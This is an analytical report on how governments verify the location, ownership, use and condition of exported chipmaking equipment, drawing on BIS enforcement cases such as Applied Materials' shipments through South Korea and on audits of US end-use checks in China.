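# Verifying where exported chipmaking equipment is and how it is used

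## What has to be verified after a chipmaking machine is exported?

Export controls on chipmaking equipment let a government decide which foreign companies may own and run it. Companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan build nearly all of the advanced machines. The United States has gradually restricted sales to China since 2018, and the other two countries later did the same, because the best chips are also used for weapons, surveillance and artificial intelligence. Officials decide on a sale once, before the machine ships, but the machine then runs for many years in a foreign factory, under a government that opposes the restrictions. Verification means checking after the sale whether what the buyer declared is still true.

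In a comment on the first broad US controls of October 2022, a member of the public pointed out that a Chinese chipmaker could resell part or all of a production line to a company that makes military products, and doubted that the US government could do much about it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), or BIS, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls on dual-use goods, conceded that transfers inside China "are a concern". It replied that such transfers already need authorization, that equipment exporters typically have staff on site, and that some licenses require a Chinese import certificate.

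### The machines

A fab is a factory that makes chips on silicon wafers, thin discs that measure 300 millimeters across in modern plants. It builds each chip in layers, repeating a similar series of steps for each one. Deposition machines lay a film over the wafer, sometimes one layer of atoms at a time. A lithography machine, or scanner, prints a pattern on the wafer with light, and etch machines carve that pattern into the material with ionized gas. Ion implanters fire charged atoms into the silicon to change its electrical behavior, and inspection machines measure the features and look for defects. A logic chip of the 7-nanometer generation (smaller numbers mean newer generations) needs more than 80 lithography steps, according to *The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

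The five largest makers of chipmaking equipment hold 80 to 85 percent of the world market, according to *Protecting the Foundation*, McGuire's (2025) testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. They are Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. Equipment accounts for 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab.

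Lithography is the most concentrated part of the trade, and only ASML makes extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) scanners. These print with 13.5-nanometer light, which they produce by firing a laser at tin droplets 50,000 times a second. One costs $150 million to $400 million, by the American Enterprise Institute's figures, and contains more than 100,000 parts. McGuire compares its vacuum chamber to a bus and says shipping a scanner takes three Boeing 747s.

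Immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) scanners use 193-nanometer light and a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer, which sharpens the image. ASML ships about 90 percent of them, and Nikon is the other established maker. In *Lithography War* (2026), @lithos_graphein, a pseudonymous writer with 30 years in the lithography business, judges Nikon's machines to be as good as ASML's. Immersion scanners are smaller and cheaper than EUV machines, though one still fills a good part of a room. The think tank's totals imply a price of roughly $55 million to $78 million each.

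An EUV scanner makes sense only for advanced chips, but an immersion scanner is commonly used for older ones, such as the 28-nanometer chips in cars and appliances. It can also make 7-nanometer chips if the fab prints the finest layers in several exposures. Much other equipment can also be used for both older and advanced chips. In December 2024 BIS moved less advanced DUV scanners, along with certain etch, deposition, annealing and cleaning machines, into a new category for tools that help to make advanced chips but also have "legitimate applications in non-advanced-node production". It did not set a nationwide license requirement for that category. The same model can therefore be lawful in one Chinese building and unlawful in the next, and a visitor cannot tell which by looking at the machine.

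### What the rules restrict

In US law, an export is a shipment out of the United States, and a reexport is a shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. An in-country transfer is a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. It can happen without the item moving, as when a new company takes over a machine or the owner puts it to a different end use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) gives an example of a move that is not a transfer, in which an exporter ships a machine to a warehouse and the buyer later installs it in the fab named at the time of export. Diversion is the general term for sending an item to a place or user, or putting it to a use, that its export authorization did not allow.

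The American controls combine bans on certain machines for the whole of China with much wider bans on particular fabs. BIS puts companies on its Entity List, which means that a supplier needs a license to send them US-controlled goods. McGuire, who worked on these policies at the White House and the State Department, compared the American rules with those of the Netherlands and Japan in November 2025:

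| | United States | Netherlands and Japan |
|---|---|---|
| All of China | Ban on EUV and on a set of other tools necessary for advanced chips, with their specially designed components | Largely the same, but some immersion scanners still ship |
| Advanced fabs | Ban on all US tools, including basic ones; sixteen fabs added to the Entity List | Ban on some further advanced tools; basic tools still allowed |
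| Servicing | No work by US persons on any equipment at an advanced fab | Mostly unrestricted |
| Parts for Chinese toolmakers | Ban covering most of the large toolmakers | No ban, except on parts specially designed for tools under a country-wide ban |

The Dutch government has barred EUV exports to China since 2019. In January 2023 the American, Dutch and Japanese governments reportedly reached an informal agreement on other lithography tools, and each then wrote its own rules. Japan widened its list of controlled equipment. The Netherlands began to require licenses for advanced immersion scanners but did not extend the requirement until September 2024. By the American Enterprise Institute's count, the delay gave Chinese fabs two years to stockpile.

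BIS also claims authority over some machines that no American company built. It treats even one chip in a foreign-made tool as a warning sign that American technology went into the tool and that US rules may apply. Key allies are exempt from this extension of US rules, so decisions on scanners that ASML ships from the Netherlands fall mainly to the Dutch authorities. In November 2026 the US Senate's defense bill included a measure, the MATCH Act, that would ban all sales of immersion scanners to China. The Dutch trade minister told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*).

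### Four claims about one scanner

To check whether a sale has stayed within its terms, a government may need to confirm where the machine is, who controls it, what it makes, and whether anyone has upgraded it or stripped it for parts. This could apply, for example, to an immersion scanner that ASML lawfully sells to a Chinese fab that makes 28-nanometer chips and is not on any restricted-party list.

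The first thing to verify is the machine's location. After three years, a chipmaker might close the hall that houses its scanner and truck the machine to another of its own plants, several hundred kilometers away, to do the same work. The user and the use would not have changed, so the move would not be an in-country transfer under US rules. But the address on file would be wrong, and an inspector who went there would find an empty floor. Moving the scanner to a third country would count as a reexport if US rules covered the machine.

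Even a machine's location, which sounds easy to verify, can be disputed. In June 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV scanner could be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). The dispute arose even though EUV scanners are the largest and rarest machines in the industry and ASML is their only manufacturer.

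Verification also has to cover who controls a scanner, because that can change while the scanner stays in place. For example, a firm that takes direction from a chipmaker on the Entity List could buy the fab and keep its staff and name. Location checks would not detect this, and the evidence for it tends to be indirect. The "red flags" that BIS lists for exporters include a new customer whose senior managers or leading process engineers overlap with those of a listed company, a new customer requesting service on equipment that the supplier designed for a company now on the list, and an order for fab equipment from a distributor that has no factory.

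For now, proving that a listed company owns the fab may not by itself establish a violation. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule that extended its restrictions on listed companies to their affiliates, and then suspended it. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through January 10, 2027.

A machine's use can change while its owner and address stay the same. If a fab's engineers print the critical layers two, three or four times over, a scanner that made 28-nanometer chips can make 7-nanometer ones. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, produced and sold 7-nanometer chips in 2022 without EUV machines. For equipment under US jurisdiction, the new end use amounts to an in-country transfer even though the machine has not moved.

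If a passage links an older fab to an advanced one, the advanced fab can send wafers through the older fab's scanner and bring them back without moving the machine. BIS added a red flag for this case too, treating two physically connected buildings as one facility for licensing when one of them makes advanced chips, unless the exporter can show that the other does not.

The last thing to verify is the machine's condition, because upgrades can help it make finer chips. To make finer chips, an immersion scanner must align each exposure almost exactly with the last and complete the extra exposures quickly. Better parts, measuring equipment and software all help. The December 2024 rule added hardware and software that raise the productivity of controlled DUV scanners to the control list. BIS also clarified that a software key that gives access to a machine, or renews the right to use it, needs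 the same authorization as the machine. Keys that switch on dormant features of a working machine remain under older BIS policies, which vary by type of goods. An upgrade can arrive as a file, with no shipment for customs to inspect, or be developed domestically. Chinese engineers have reportedly built their own tools for making 7-nanometer chips on older ASML equipment.

A fab could also strip an exported scanner, removing the light source and selling it to a restricted chipmaker that cannot buy spares for its own scanner. The frame, with its serial number, would stay at the declared address, so an inspector who checked only the number would record the machine as present.

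Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others. Governments care most about how the equipment is used, which is also the hardest thing to see from outside, so in practice the rules use the fab's identity and address as proxies for what happens inside it. One US rule, License Exception RFF, does require exporters to report on use directly. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created it in December 2024 to let certain listed fabs that do not yet make advanced chips buy ordinary equipment, but not immersion scanners. The exporter must notify BIS 45 days before shipping, report the installation within 30 days of completing it, and confirm every year that the equipment is not making advanced chips. If it learns that the use has changed, it must tell BIS within one business day. BIS expected 306 installation reports and 102 annual confirmations a year, although only one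 company was eligible at the start. All of these reports come from the seller, about a fab that belongs to its customer.

### What makes a machine easy or hard to follow

A scanner is easier to track than an AI chip, which fits in a coat pocket. Two companies' sales records would list nearly every immersion scanner that has left its factory. Moving one requires heavy transport and a prepared site at the destination. Suppliers usually customize such equipment for the user or install it themselves, so BIS regards an order from a distributor as suspicious.

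The best aid to verification, though, may be the machines' need for maintenance. DUV scanners require specialized maintenance about every six months, according to the American Enterprise Institute, and ASML often does the work on site. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV scanners running without this servicing. Whoever holds a diverted scanner must either ask the manufacturer to service it, which would reveal the machine, or maintain it without the manufacturer's help.

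However, US companies stopped all on-site and remote support at advanced Chinese fabs once BIS restricted it. The on-site staff BIS pointed to in 2023 are therefore still at the older fabs, where American machines are supposed to be, but not at the advanced fabs to which the machines might be diverted. ASML's engineers were still visiting both older and advanced fabs when McGuire testified.

Verification is harder because a scanner that fills three cargo planes travels in many crates, none of which is recognizable as a scanner. Unlawful shipments can also be hidden in the lawful trade in components, since the Netherlands and Japan let their companies sell most parts to Chinese toolmakers. Fedasiuk and Torres accept that a buyer might collect restricted components through other countries and assemble them at home, but they consider this much harder and slower than buying a complete machine.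 That seems right for a whole scanner, but it is less reassuring for a spare part that keeps an existing scanner running.

Time also complicates verification. The two authors write that a well-serviced DUV scanner could stay in operation indefinitely. In that time, a fab may change hands, resell a production line, or be added to an export-control list that did not exist when it bought the machine. A scanner that left the Netherlands before its model needed a license also has no license conditions, so the buyer may never have made a promise that anyone could now check.

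### How many scanners are in China

No public inventory shows how many immersion scanners China has bought, and the best-explained estimate covers only 2024. ASML shipped 374 DUV machines worldwide that year, including 129 immersion scanners, and Chinese buyers accounted for 70 percent of its immersion sales. Applying that share to the 129 scanners, the American Enterprise Institute estimates that China bought close to 90, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, most of them from the NXT:1980Fi series.

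The calculation assumes that a share of sales is also a share of machines. If the 70 percent measures money, and Chinese fabs bought cheaper models than other customers did, the number of machines would be higher. The calculation also leaves out Nikon and any second-hand purchases. As a rough check, ASML's total sales to China that year were nearly $12 billion, enough to cover scanners worth $5 billion to $7 billion as well as dry DUV machines and service.

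The think tank puts the whole installed fleet at only "several hundred". @lithos_graphein estimates 350 immersion scanners worth more than $25 billion, or a little over $70 million each, which is within the price range that the 2024 figures imply. The two estimates are similar in scale, but neither would serve as a baseline for inspections, which need a list of individual machines and their addresses. The fleet is also still growing. ASML expects China to provide about 20 percent of its total sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

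A small error in the count of machines could matter. An immersion scanner that printed 275 wafers an hour all year would make 2.4 million passes. A 7-nanometer chip has about a dozen critical layers that need two to four exposures each, or 24 to 48 passes per wafer, so a scanner that did nothing else could in theory handle the critical layers of 50,000 to 100,000 wafers a year. Downtime and the chip's other layers would bring the real figure well below that, but ten unlisted scanners would still add up to a substantial production line.

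## How has controlled equipment reached restricted chipmakers?

Between January and April 2026, BIS settled four cases against companies whose goods had reached SMIC, which has been on the Entity List since December 2020. These settlements are the best public evidence of how US-controlled equipment reaches a restricted fab. By BIS's account, all four suppliers knew that SMIC would receive the goods. None of the cases involved smuggling, and an inspector would have found the goods in the fabs where the suppliers expected them to be.

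The settlements are useful evidence of how suppliers break the rules, but the sample is too skewed to be good evidence of how often buyers cheat. Almost every case in BIS's recent run involved SMIC, according to Kharon, a company that analyzes sanctions risk, and all four defendants were firms that BIS could reach. BIS can subpoena a company with business in the United States, read its emails and fine it. It can't do that to a Chinese fab that sells a machine to another Chinese fab, and it might never open a case on a buyer who lied well enough.

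### Ion implanters by way of South Korea

Applied Materials has sold equipment to SMIC since the Chinese company was founded in 2000. Between 2016 and 2020, SMIC bought 180 of its machines for about $1.4 billion. Most of the machines needed no license at the time. The ion implanters came from a plant in Gloucester, Massachusetts. The plant built them as large modules and shipped these straight to the customer in containers marked with SMIC's name. At the fab, installers joined the modules to an outer enclosure and an automation unit that came from Singapore.

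In spring 2020 Applied Materials' trade-compliance staff expected Washington to restrict sales to SMIC and began discussing another way to supply it. BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, issued in February 2026, reconstructs what followed from the company's internal documents. The company's Gloucester plant made its last unlicensed direct shipment to SMIC on September 21, 2020. Four days later BIS sent Applied Materials an "is-informed" letter, which required it to get a license to send SMIC certain goods, including implanters, because BIS saw an unacceptable risk of military use. The next day a managing director at the subsidiary that runs the plant told employees that "we need to go into hyper drive on [South] Korea". In December BIS put SMIC and several subsidiaries on the Entity List, which extended the license requirement to everything under US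 jurisdiction.

Applied Materials called the Korean route "dual-build". When SMIC placed an order, workers in Gloucester partly built the modules and shipped them to a subsidiary in South Korea, along with nearly all the parts needed to complete them, including power supplies, controllers and operating software. Until then the Korean site had mostly refurbished used implanters, so the company expanded it and paid for new test equipment. The site's staff and a local contractor finished and tested the modules and sent them on to SMIC. One type of module needed no work in South Korea and was stored there until the others were ready. Applied Materials continued to ship implanters to every other customer directly from Gloucester.

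Between March 2021 and June 3, 2022, Applied Materials shipped the modules of 54 implanters to SMIC's subsidiaries by this route, about one every eight days. They were worth $118.5 million in total. BIS also charged two attempted shipments, in November 2020 and July 2022, worth $3.9 million each, for a total of 56 violations involving about $126 million of equipment.

Potential sales and licensing delays drove the decision. The company had applied for licenses in late 2020 and was still waiting for answers. It estimated its implanter sales to SMIC at $112 million to $150 million a year, and one manager warned in January 2021 that competitors were telling SMIC they could deliver immediately. SMIC also pressed the company, telling its leaders that implanters were the bottleneck in expanding one of SMIC's Beijing operations.

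The compliance staff justified the route by reasoning that the work in South Korea turned the implanters into Korean products. US export rules cover American-made goods wherever they go, but they usually cover a foreign-made machine only when controlled American content makes up more than 25 percent of it. The staff relied on "substantial transformation", a concept from customs law, and gave great weight to the hours of labor performed in South Korea. The company's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff manually overrode the block when an order met the criteria on a checklist.

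BIS replied that the phrase appears nowhere in the export regulations and that hours of labor are irrelevant. In its view, a machine is still American after assembly and testing abroad if its production begins in the United States and nearly all its parts come from there. The 25 percent threshold therefore did not apply, because it covers only foreign-made machines.

It is harder to judge how honest the mistake was. BIS accepted that the company had misunderstood the rules, and Applied Materials (2026) announced that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their own investigations without action. The company was also asking BIS throughout for licenses to ship implanters directly, which a firm trying to hide the trade would be unlikely to do. But it designed the route for a single customer, began planning it before any restriction existed, and sped it up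 the day after the letter arrived. The staff may well have believed their reading of the law and also preferred it because it preserved the sales.

Federal prosecutors in Massachusetts sent Applied Materials the first known subpoena in August 2022, according to a company filing quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US continues to investigate Applied Materials for doing business with Chinese entities*. This was a month after the last attempted shipment. The company disclosed the subpoena that October but described it only as a request about "certain China customer shipments". In November 2023 Reuters reported, citing unnamed people, that the Justice Department was examining unlicensed sales to SMIC worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and BNN Bloomberg (2023) carried the company's response. BIS also issued subpoenas that month and again in May 2024. The company settled in February 2026, almost five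 years after the first machine left South Korea.

Applied Materials sought licenses for direct shipments to SMIC from October 2020 to June 2022, so BIS knew that SMIC wanted implanters and that the company wanted to supply them. In the meantime, however, the company shipped unfinished equipment from Massachusetts to its own subsidiary in an allied country.

For each violation, BIS may fine a company up to $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. It fined Applied Materials $252,500,300, the maximum of twice the transaction value. *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026), a note by the American law firm Fenwick, ranks this as the second-highest penalty in BIS's history. The fine was about 1 percent of the company's revenue in fiscal year 2022.

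Applied Materials must also audit its 2026 and 2027 exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and transfers within the country, and send BIS the results by July 2027 and July 2028. BIS suspended a three-year ban on the company's exports and will waive it if the company pays and delivers the audits on time.

The order contains no provision about the 54 implanters, such as one requiring Applied Materials to recover them, disable them or report on their use. But the government has a detailed record of where the company sent them. BIS attached a schedule to its charges that lists the date, value, model and receiving SMIC subsidiary for each shipment. Investigators needed a subpoena to get this information, but they did not need to search any fabs.

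### Parts and supplies bought inside China

The other three settlements concern much cheaper goods. These goods are all classified as EAR99, the catch-all category for items that US rules cover but that are not on any control list. They usually don't need a license, but they do when they are for a company on the Entity List.

| Supplier | Goods that reached SMIC | Dates of the transactions | From first transaction to settlement | Penalty |
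|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exyte (Germany) | 884 flowmeters, pressure transmitters and other instruments | March 2021 to March 2022 | 4 years 10 months | $1.5 million |
| Coastal PVA Technology (California) | Wafer-cleaning brushes, in 18 sales | May 2021 to May 2024 | 4 years 11 months | $1.7 million, suspended for a year |
| Solventum (Minnesota) | 87 membrane contactors, which take dissolved gas out of liquids | December 2023 to January 2024 | 2 years 3 months | $1.6 million |

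Exyte designs and builds factories, and its Shanghai subsidiary was buying instruments for a fab that SMIC was building in Beijing. According to BIS's *Order Relating to Exyte Management GmbH*, suppliers in China delivered the goods, worth about $2.85 million. Because the goods did not cross a border when they were sold to SMIC, customs officers had no chance to stop them. Exyte's staff knew who the user was but did not realize that US law could apply to a sale between two companies in China. When the firm learned of the transfers, it investigated them, reported itself to BIS and later admitted the conduct. Without that report, BIS would have had to detect the transfer of flowmeters within China on its own.

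Coastal makes sponge-like brushes that clean silicon wafers after etching. BIS's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2026) to the company alleges that it sold about $400,000 worth of brushes and related products to two SMIC companies in Beijing through two Chinese distributors. Coastal shipped some boxes to the distributors, which passed them on, and sent others directly to SMIC even though a distributor was the buyer on paper. BIS alleged that Coastal knew the destination of every shipment. Coastal had no formal export compliance procedures, and after BIS contacted it, a senior executive said the company had not known that such sales needed a license. Coastal stopped the sales once BIS told it that they did.

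By then the sales had gone on for three years and averaged roughly $22,000 each. BIS suspended the penalty because Coastal had shown that it could afford to pay little, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Settles With Semiconductor Equipment Manufacturer That Exported EAR99 Technology* (2026). The company has to train its compliance staff within six months and audit itself within nine.

Solventum, a medical products company, had held BIS licenses to supply SMIC's southern subsidiary. BIS partly suspended them in November 2023, but the company's membrane contactors were on their way to the subsidiary the next month. Global Sanctions' *US reaches settlement agreement with Solventum over unlawful liqui-cel exports* (2026) adds that the company had known since November 2022 where the goods were going but never sought a separate license for that order. Suppliers can accept orders under licenses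 that are later suspended, so open orders need to be rechecked when licenses change.

None of these goods would let a fab make chips it could not make before, but a fab cannot run for long without its instruments and cleaning supplies. Putting a tracking device on a $22,000 box of brushes is not practical. The usable evidence is repeat orders, delivery addresses and the names on invoices, which the supplier has and often a distributor has too. In the Coastal case, the distributors were in China, where BIS could not easily reach them, but the supplier's own knowledge was enough to make the case.

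### Selling to a company that is not on the list

During the period BIS investigated, Applied Materials also kept shipping to SMIC affiliates that were not on the Entity List. BIS mentioned these sales in its order but did not charge them as violations. Until BIS lists a sister company or new subsidiary by name, a supplier can generally sell it any machine that is not banned for all of China.

The best evidence on the size of this trade comes from *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the US House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committee spent 11 months collecting sales data from the five largest equipment makers. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with these companies in 2024, which was 39 percent of the companies' combined revenue and 66 percent more than in 2022.

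Between 2022 and 2024, customers that the committee calls restricted accounted for 45 percent of the combined China revenue of four of the five toolmakers. The committee counted companies on any of three US lists, one of which restricts only investment, along with their known affiliates. It used their 2025 status, so the total includes sales to firms that were unrestricted when they bought the machines. The committee wrote that it had not looked for illegal conduct and was not accusing any toolmaker of breaking American, Dutch or Japanese law.

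Three of those customers, SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn, show how slow BIS can be to list companies. Each was among the top 30 Chinese customers of all five toolmakers. In October 2024 the committee's leaders told the Commerce Department that the three appeared to belong to a secret chip network run by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. BIS listed them that December. The link was fairly easy to see, because the state investment company that owns SwaySure and Pengxinxu also owns Pengxinwei, a fab that makes chips for Huawei and that BIS had listed in December 2022. For two years, suppliers could sell to the listed fab's sister companies under much looser rules than applied to the fab itself.

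The committee suspects that some suppliers adjusted to this. It wrote that Lam Research "may have shifted some sales" in 2023 and 2024 away from companies that BIS had already restricted and toward newer substitutes that it had not. Revenue figures cannot confirm this suspicion, because sales could move in the same way if the restricted fabs stopped buying while the new ones were fitting out their first halls. The figures also cannot show whether any machine later went from an unlisted buyer to a listed one, although the committee warned that Chinese companies can move equipment suited to both older and advanced chips from one fab to another.

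Other sales to restricted companies were lawful. BIS put SMIC on the list under a permissive licensing policy and then, the committee found, granted licenses for chipmaking equipment. Toolmakers outside the United States earned substantially more from restricted Chinese companies as Washington tightened the rules for American toolmakers. A Dutch or Japanese machine found in a listed fab would often have been sold lawfully.

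An unlisted fab could also share its machines with an advanced fab next door, which is the risk BIS's red flag for connected buildings addresses. None of the four SMIC settlements was based on such sharing, so the concern is better documented than the practice.

In September 2025 BIS tried to deal with unlisted affiliates all at once by issuing the affiliates rule, which it has since suspended. According to Kharon, the rule covers any foreign company in which listed parties together hold 50 percent or more. If two listed chipmakers owned 30 percent and 20 percent of a new fab, for example, a supplier would need a license to sell to the fab. If the fab owned half of a parts dealer, the rule would cover the dealer too, although the chipmakers' combined indirect stake in it would be only 25 percent.

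The rule also moves part of the burden of investigation from BIS, which has to identify each new company before listing it, to the exporter. An exporter that knows a listed party owns some share of a customer must find out how large the share is. If it cannot, it must apply for a license before going ahead.

Even so, the rule covers only companies that a listed company owns. It leaves out companies that a listed company controls without owning, as well as the listed company's parent and the parent's other subsidiaries. Pengxinwei's listing would therefore not have covered SwaySure or Pengxinxu unless BIS had also listed the state investor above them. The committee also said that Chinese companies can cooperate to get around the controls without any formal corporate tie.

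The rule was in effect for about six weeks before BIS suspended it until November 2026, following trade talks between the American and Chinese leaders. According to Kharon, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent signaled two months ahead that the suspension would be extended into January 2027, citing efforts to reach a broader deal with China. Thomson Reuters reports that BIS expected the one-year suspension to spare exporters about 245 license applications, a small number for a rule that covers every industry.

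While the affiliates rule is suspended, a sale to an unlisted affiliate can still be illegal. According to BIS guidance, the transaction is probably a violation if the affiliate is acting as an agent, front or shell for a listed company. To prove that, officials would need evidence from inside the fab of what the affiliate did with the goods, whereas under the affiliates rule they could rely on a share register.

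### Used machines and salvaged parts

A fab that replaces its equipment can sell the old machines, whole or for parts, without involving the manufacturer. This route is the least well documented, and none of the four settlements concerns a second-hand machine. BIS also has less authority over a used scanner that ASML originally shipped from the Netherlands than over an ion implanter from Massachusetts.

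In December 2025, Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) reported that scientists in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV scanner. They completed it in early 2025, and it is the size of a factory, according to StratNews Global's *China's 'Manhattan Project' Targets Semiconductors*. Former ASML engineers reverse-engineered the company's design, and the project used parts from older ASML machines that were available on secondary markets. The government has set a target of 2028 for working chips. Semafor's *China advances on its AI 'Manhattan Project'* (2025) adds that the engineers worked under false names, and that one prominent China watcher suggested the affair was a "massive security failure" by the Dutch authorities.

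These are press reports, and no government has published a case file with the parts' serial numbers or the sellers' names. The prototype they describe was still years from its production target. If the account is right, the scrap trade gave China access to part of an EUV scanner despite the Dutch ban. The sellers may not have known where the parts would end up. A manufacturer's records on a machine probably end when its owner takes it apart, so a stage or lens assembly could have gone to Shenzhen without anyone tracking it.

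ASML's denial that one of its EUV scanners had reached China concerned complete machines, so it could be accurate even if a Chinese EUV machine contained ASML components. Tracking whole scanners by serial number would confirm the denial but would not detect the components.

### The Soviet purchasing networks

During the Cold War, the Soviet Union could not order advanced Western chipmaking equipment in its own name, so it bought through intermediaries. The CIA estimated in a public report from April 1982, *Soviet Acquisition of Western Technology*, that more than ten years of illegal and clandestine purchases had brought the Soviet Union hundreds of pieces of Western microelectronics equipment worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

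One such network reached the American courts. In the late 1970s Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, controlled companies in California and West Germany that bought American technology and sent it on to the Soviet bloc. His manager in California assured the manufacturers that the goods would stay in the United States or be exported lawfully. The manufacturers did not know who their real customer was, so a visit to the declared user, or a machine that reported its own position, could have exposed the shipments. Four decades later, Applied Materials did know who its real customer was, and the same checks on the 54 implanters would only have confirmed it.

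In *United States v. Bruchhausen* (1992), a federal appeals court overturned Bruchhausen's wire fraud convictions for deceiving manufacturers about where their equipment would go. The manufacturers had received the full price, and the court held that their interest in the equipment's destination was not property that the fraud statute protected.

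## How much do on-site end-use checks reveal?

To find out whether an exported machine is still where the buyer said it would be, the US government usually sends an official to look. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) calls these visits end-use checks. Officials make a pre-license check before shipment to find out whether the buyer is a real and reliable business, and a post-shipment verification afterward to find the item and see how the buyer is using it. BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, and all but 54 were post-shipment verifications.

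Chipmaking machines should be well suited to on-site checks. A missing scanner leaves a large gap in a cleanroom, and the serial number on the frame links each machine to its maker's records. But a BIS employee first has to select the machine for a check from among millions of shipments, and an officer then has to get into the building.

### From shipping record to rating

To start a post-shipment verification, BIS's export compliance specialists search shipping records, license files and intelligence reports for risky shipments and propose the ones that deserve a visit. Once a supervisor agrees, the specialist tries to get the paperwork from the exporter: the license and its conditions, the invoice, the airway bill and, if possible, a picture of the goods. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (May 2026) describes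 this procedure in its study of checks on goods that might have reached Russia or Belarus.

The specialist then notifies the foreign government, the company or both, and an export control officer schedules the check with the help of the US embassy. These officers work from embassies and consulates and carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal year 2025. Special agents who fly in from the United States cover some of the countries where BIS has no officer.

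*Export Controls* (2004), a study by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, describes the guidelines for on-site checks at the time. The official conducting a check had to find out whether the goods were at the facility, whether the whole shipment was there, and whether the company was using it as the license stated. The official also had to note evasive answers and other signs of impropriety. The guidelines strongly recommended a physical inspection but accepted records that showed what had become of the goods. Special agents can make arrests and carry out search warrants in the United States, but they cannot conduct investigations during a check abroad, so they cannot enter part of a fab if its managers refuse.

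Afterward the officer writes a trip report and recommends one of three ratings, and a BIS supervisor makes the final decision.

| Rating | Meaning | What BIS staff should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favorable | The user is complying with the license and with US rules | Nothing |
| Unfavorable | There are signs of unauthorized use, diversion or another violation | Put the parties on the watch list and open an investigative lead |
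| Unverified | The officer could not complete the check, for example because the company refused access or nobody could find it | Put the parties on the watch list and consider them for the Unverified List |

The watch list is internal to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS looks more closely at any license application that involves a company on it, but the company and its suppliers cannot see the list. The Unverified List is public, and exporters may not use license exceptions, which are standing permissions to ship without a license, to supply a company on it. According to BIS's *Revisions to the Unverified List (UVL)* (2020), this list is for companies whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm but which it lacked the evidence to add to the Entity List.

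An unfavorable rating alone has seldom led to enforcement action. When GAO reviewed the program in 2003, Commerce Department officials said that no closed enforcement case had begun with a post-shipment verification. A senior official explained that an unfavorable result was only two people's opinion, whereas several agencies agree on a licensing decision.

GAO's study, though old, is still the most detailed public account of what inspectors do once they arrive. It reviewed the reports on 428 verifications that BIS completed between fiscal years 2000 and 2002 in countries such as China, India and Russia. BIS had rated 82 percent of them favorable, but in 62 of the favorable cases no agent had seen the item. Some of those items were portable, consumable or at another address. In 104 of the 428 cases, agents visited the importer's office instead of the company using the goods, and they still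 rated 57 of those visits favorable.

GAO also spoke to 25 companies that had received American goods. Nine said US officials had not asked them about their license conditions, and only five had a copy of the conditions. A license for chipmaking equipment might limit how fine the circuits made with it can be, and a fab manager who had never read the conditions could violate them without knowing.

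Over three-quarters of the 26 agents who answered GAO's survey had received no training in electronics or in several other fields that together accounted for 89 percent of the checks. For one license covering chipmaking tools, however, Commerce brought together engineers from its own staff and the Defense Department in February 2003, and they spent a day learning about the tools and how to judge whether a factory was complying. They then examined the equipment in China and concluded that the company had met the license conditions. Later that year Commerce adopted a day of technical training before such trips.

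A day is probably enough to learn to recognize a machine and find its serial number, and a scanner is much less likely than a portable camera to be off site when the inspector visits. It is harder to know whether today's visits are better than those GAO studied, because BIS often keeps poor records of them. For the May audit, the inspector general's staff examined 157 checks from fiscal years 2022 and 2023 and found that 111 lacked supporting documents in BIS's case system. For seven of these, the specialists could not even find the trip report. Supervisors sometimes decided the final rating without the photographs, emails or shipping papers that the officer had collected.

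### Permission from Beijing

In China an inspector also needs the government's cooperation. Until 2004 Beijing restricted the number of American checks and the kinds of goods they could cover. That year the two governments signed the End Use Visit Understanding, which set rules for arranging visits and allowed more of them. The text is classified, but GAO's *Export Controls* (2008) describes some of how it works. For certain licensed goods worth more than $50,000, the exporter must obtain an End-User Statement from China's Ministry of Commerce. The statement names the importer, the end user and the intended use, describes the goods, and gives American officials a basis for asking to see them later.

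In October 2007 the ministry prohibited organizations in China from hosting foreign governments for interviews or investigations about export controls without its permission. Even a fab willing to show an American officer its machines therefore needs the ministry's permission first. The ministry also knows in advance which company the officer plans to visit, and a company with something to hide could learn of the visit beforehand too.

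It is not clear how many chipmaking machines American officials have seen under this arrangement. From fiscal year 2002 through 2007, Commerce approved 1,466 licenses to ship chipmaking equipment and materials to China, and 903 of them required a verification. Commerce would not let GAO publish how many verifications had been carried out, because it thought the figure could help people who break the rules. GAO wrote only that the checks "remain limited".

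In October 2022, BIS adopted a policy to deter host governments from blocking checks. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* describes the policy's two 60-day deadlines. If a host government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS starts to put the company on the Unverified List. If the government still has not allowed the check after another 60 days, BIS starts to move the company to the Entity List. BIS also amended its rules so that a government's sustained obstruction could justify an Entity List entry. Previously, BIS had needed information about the company's own conduct.

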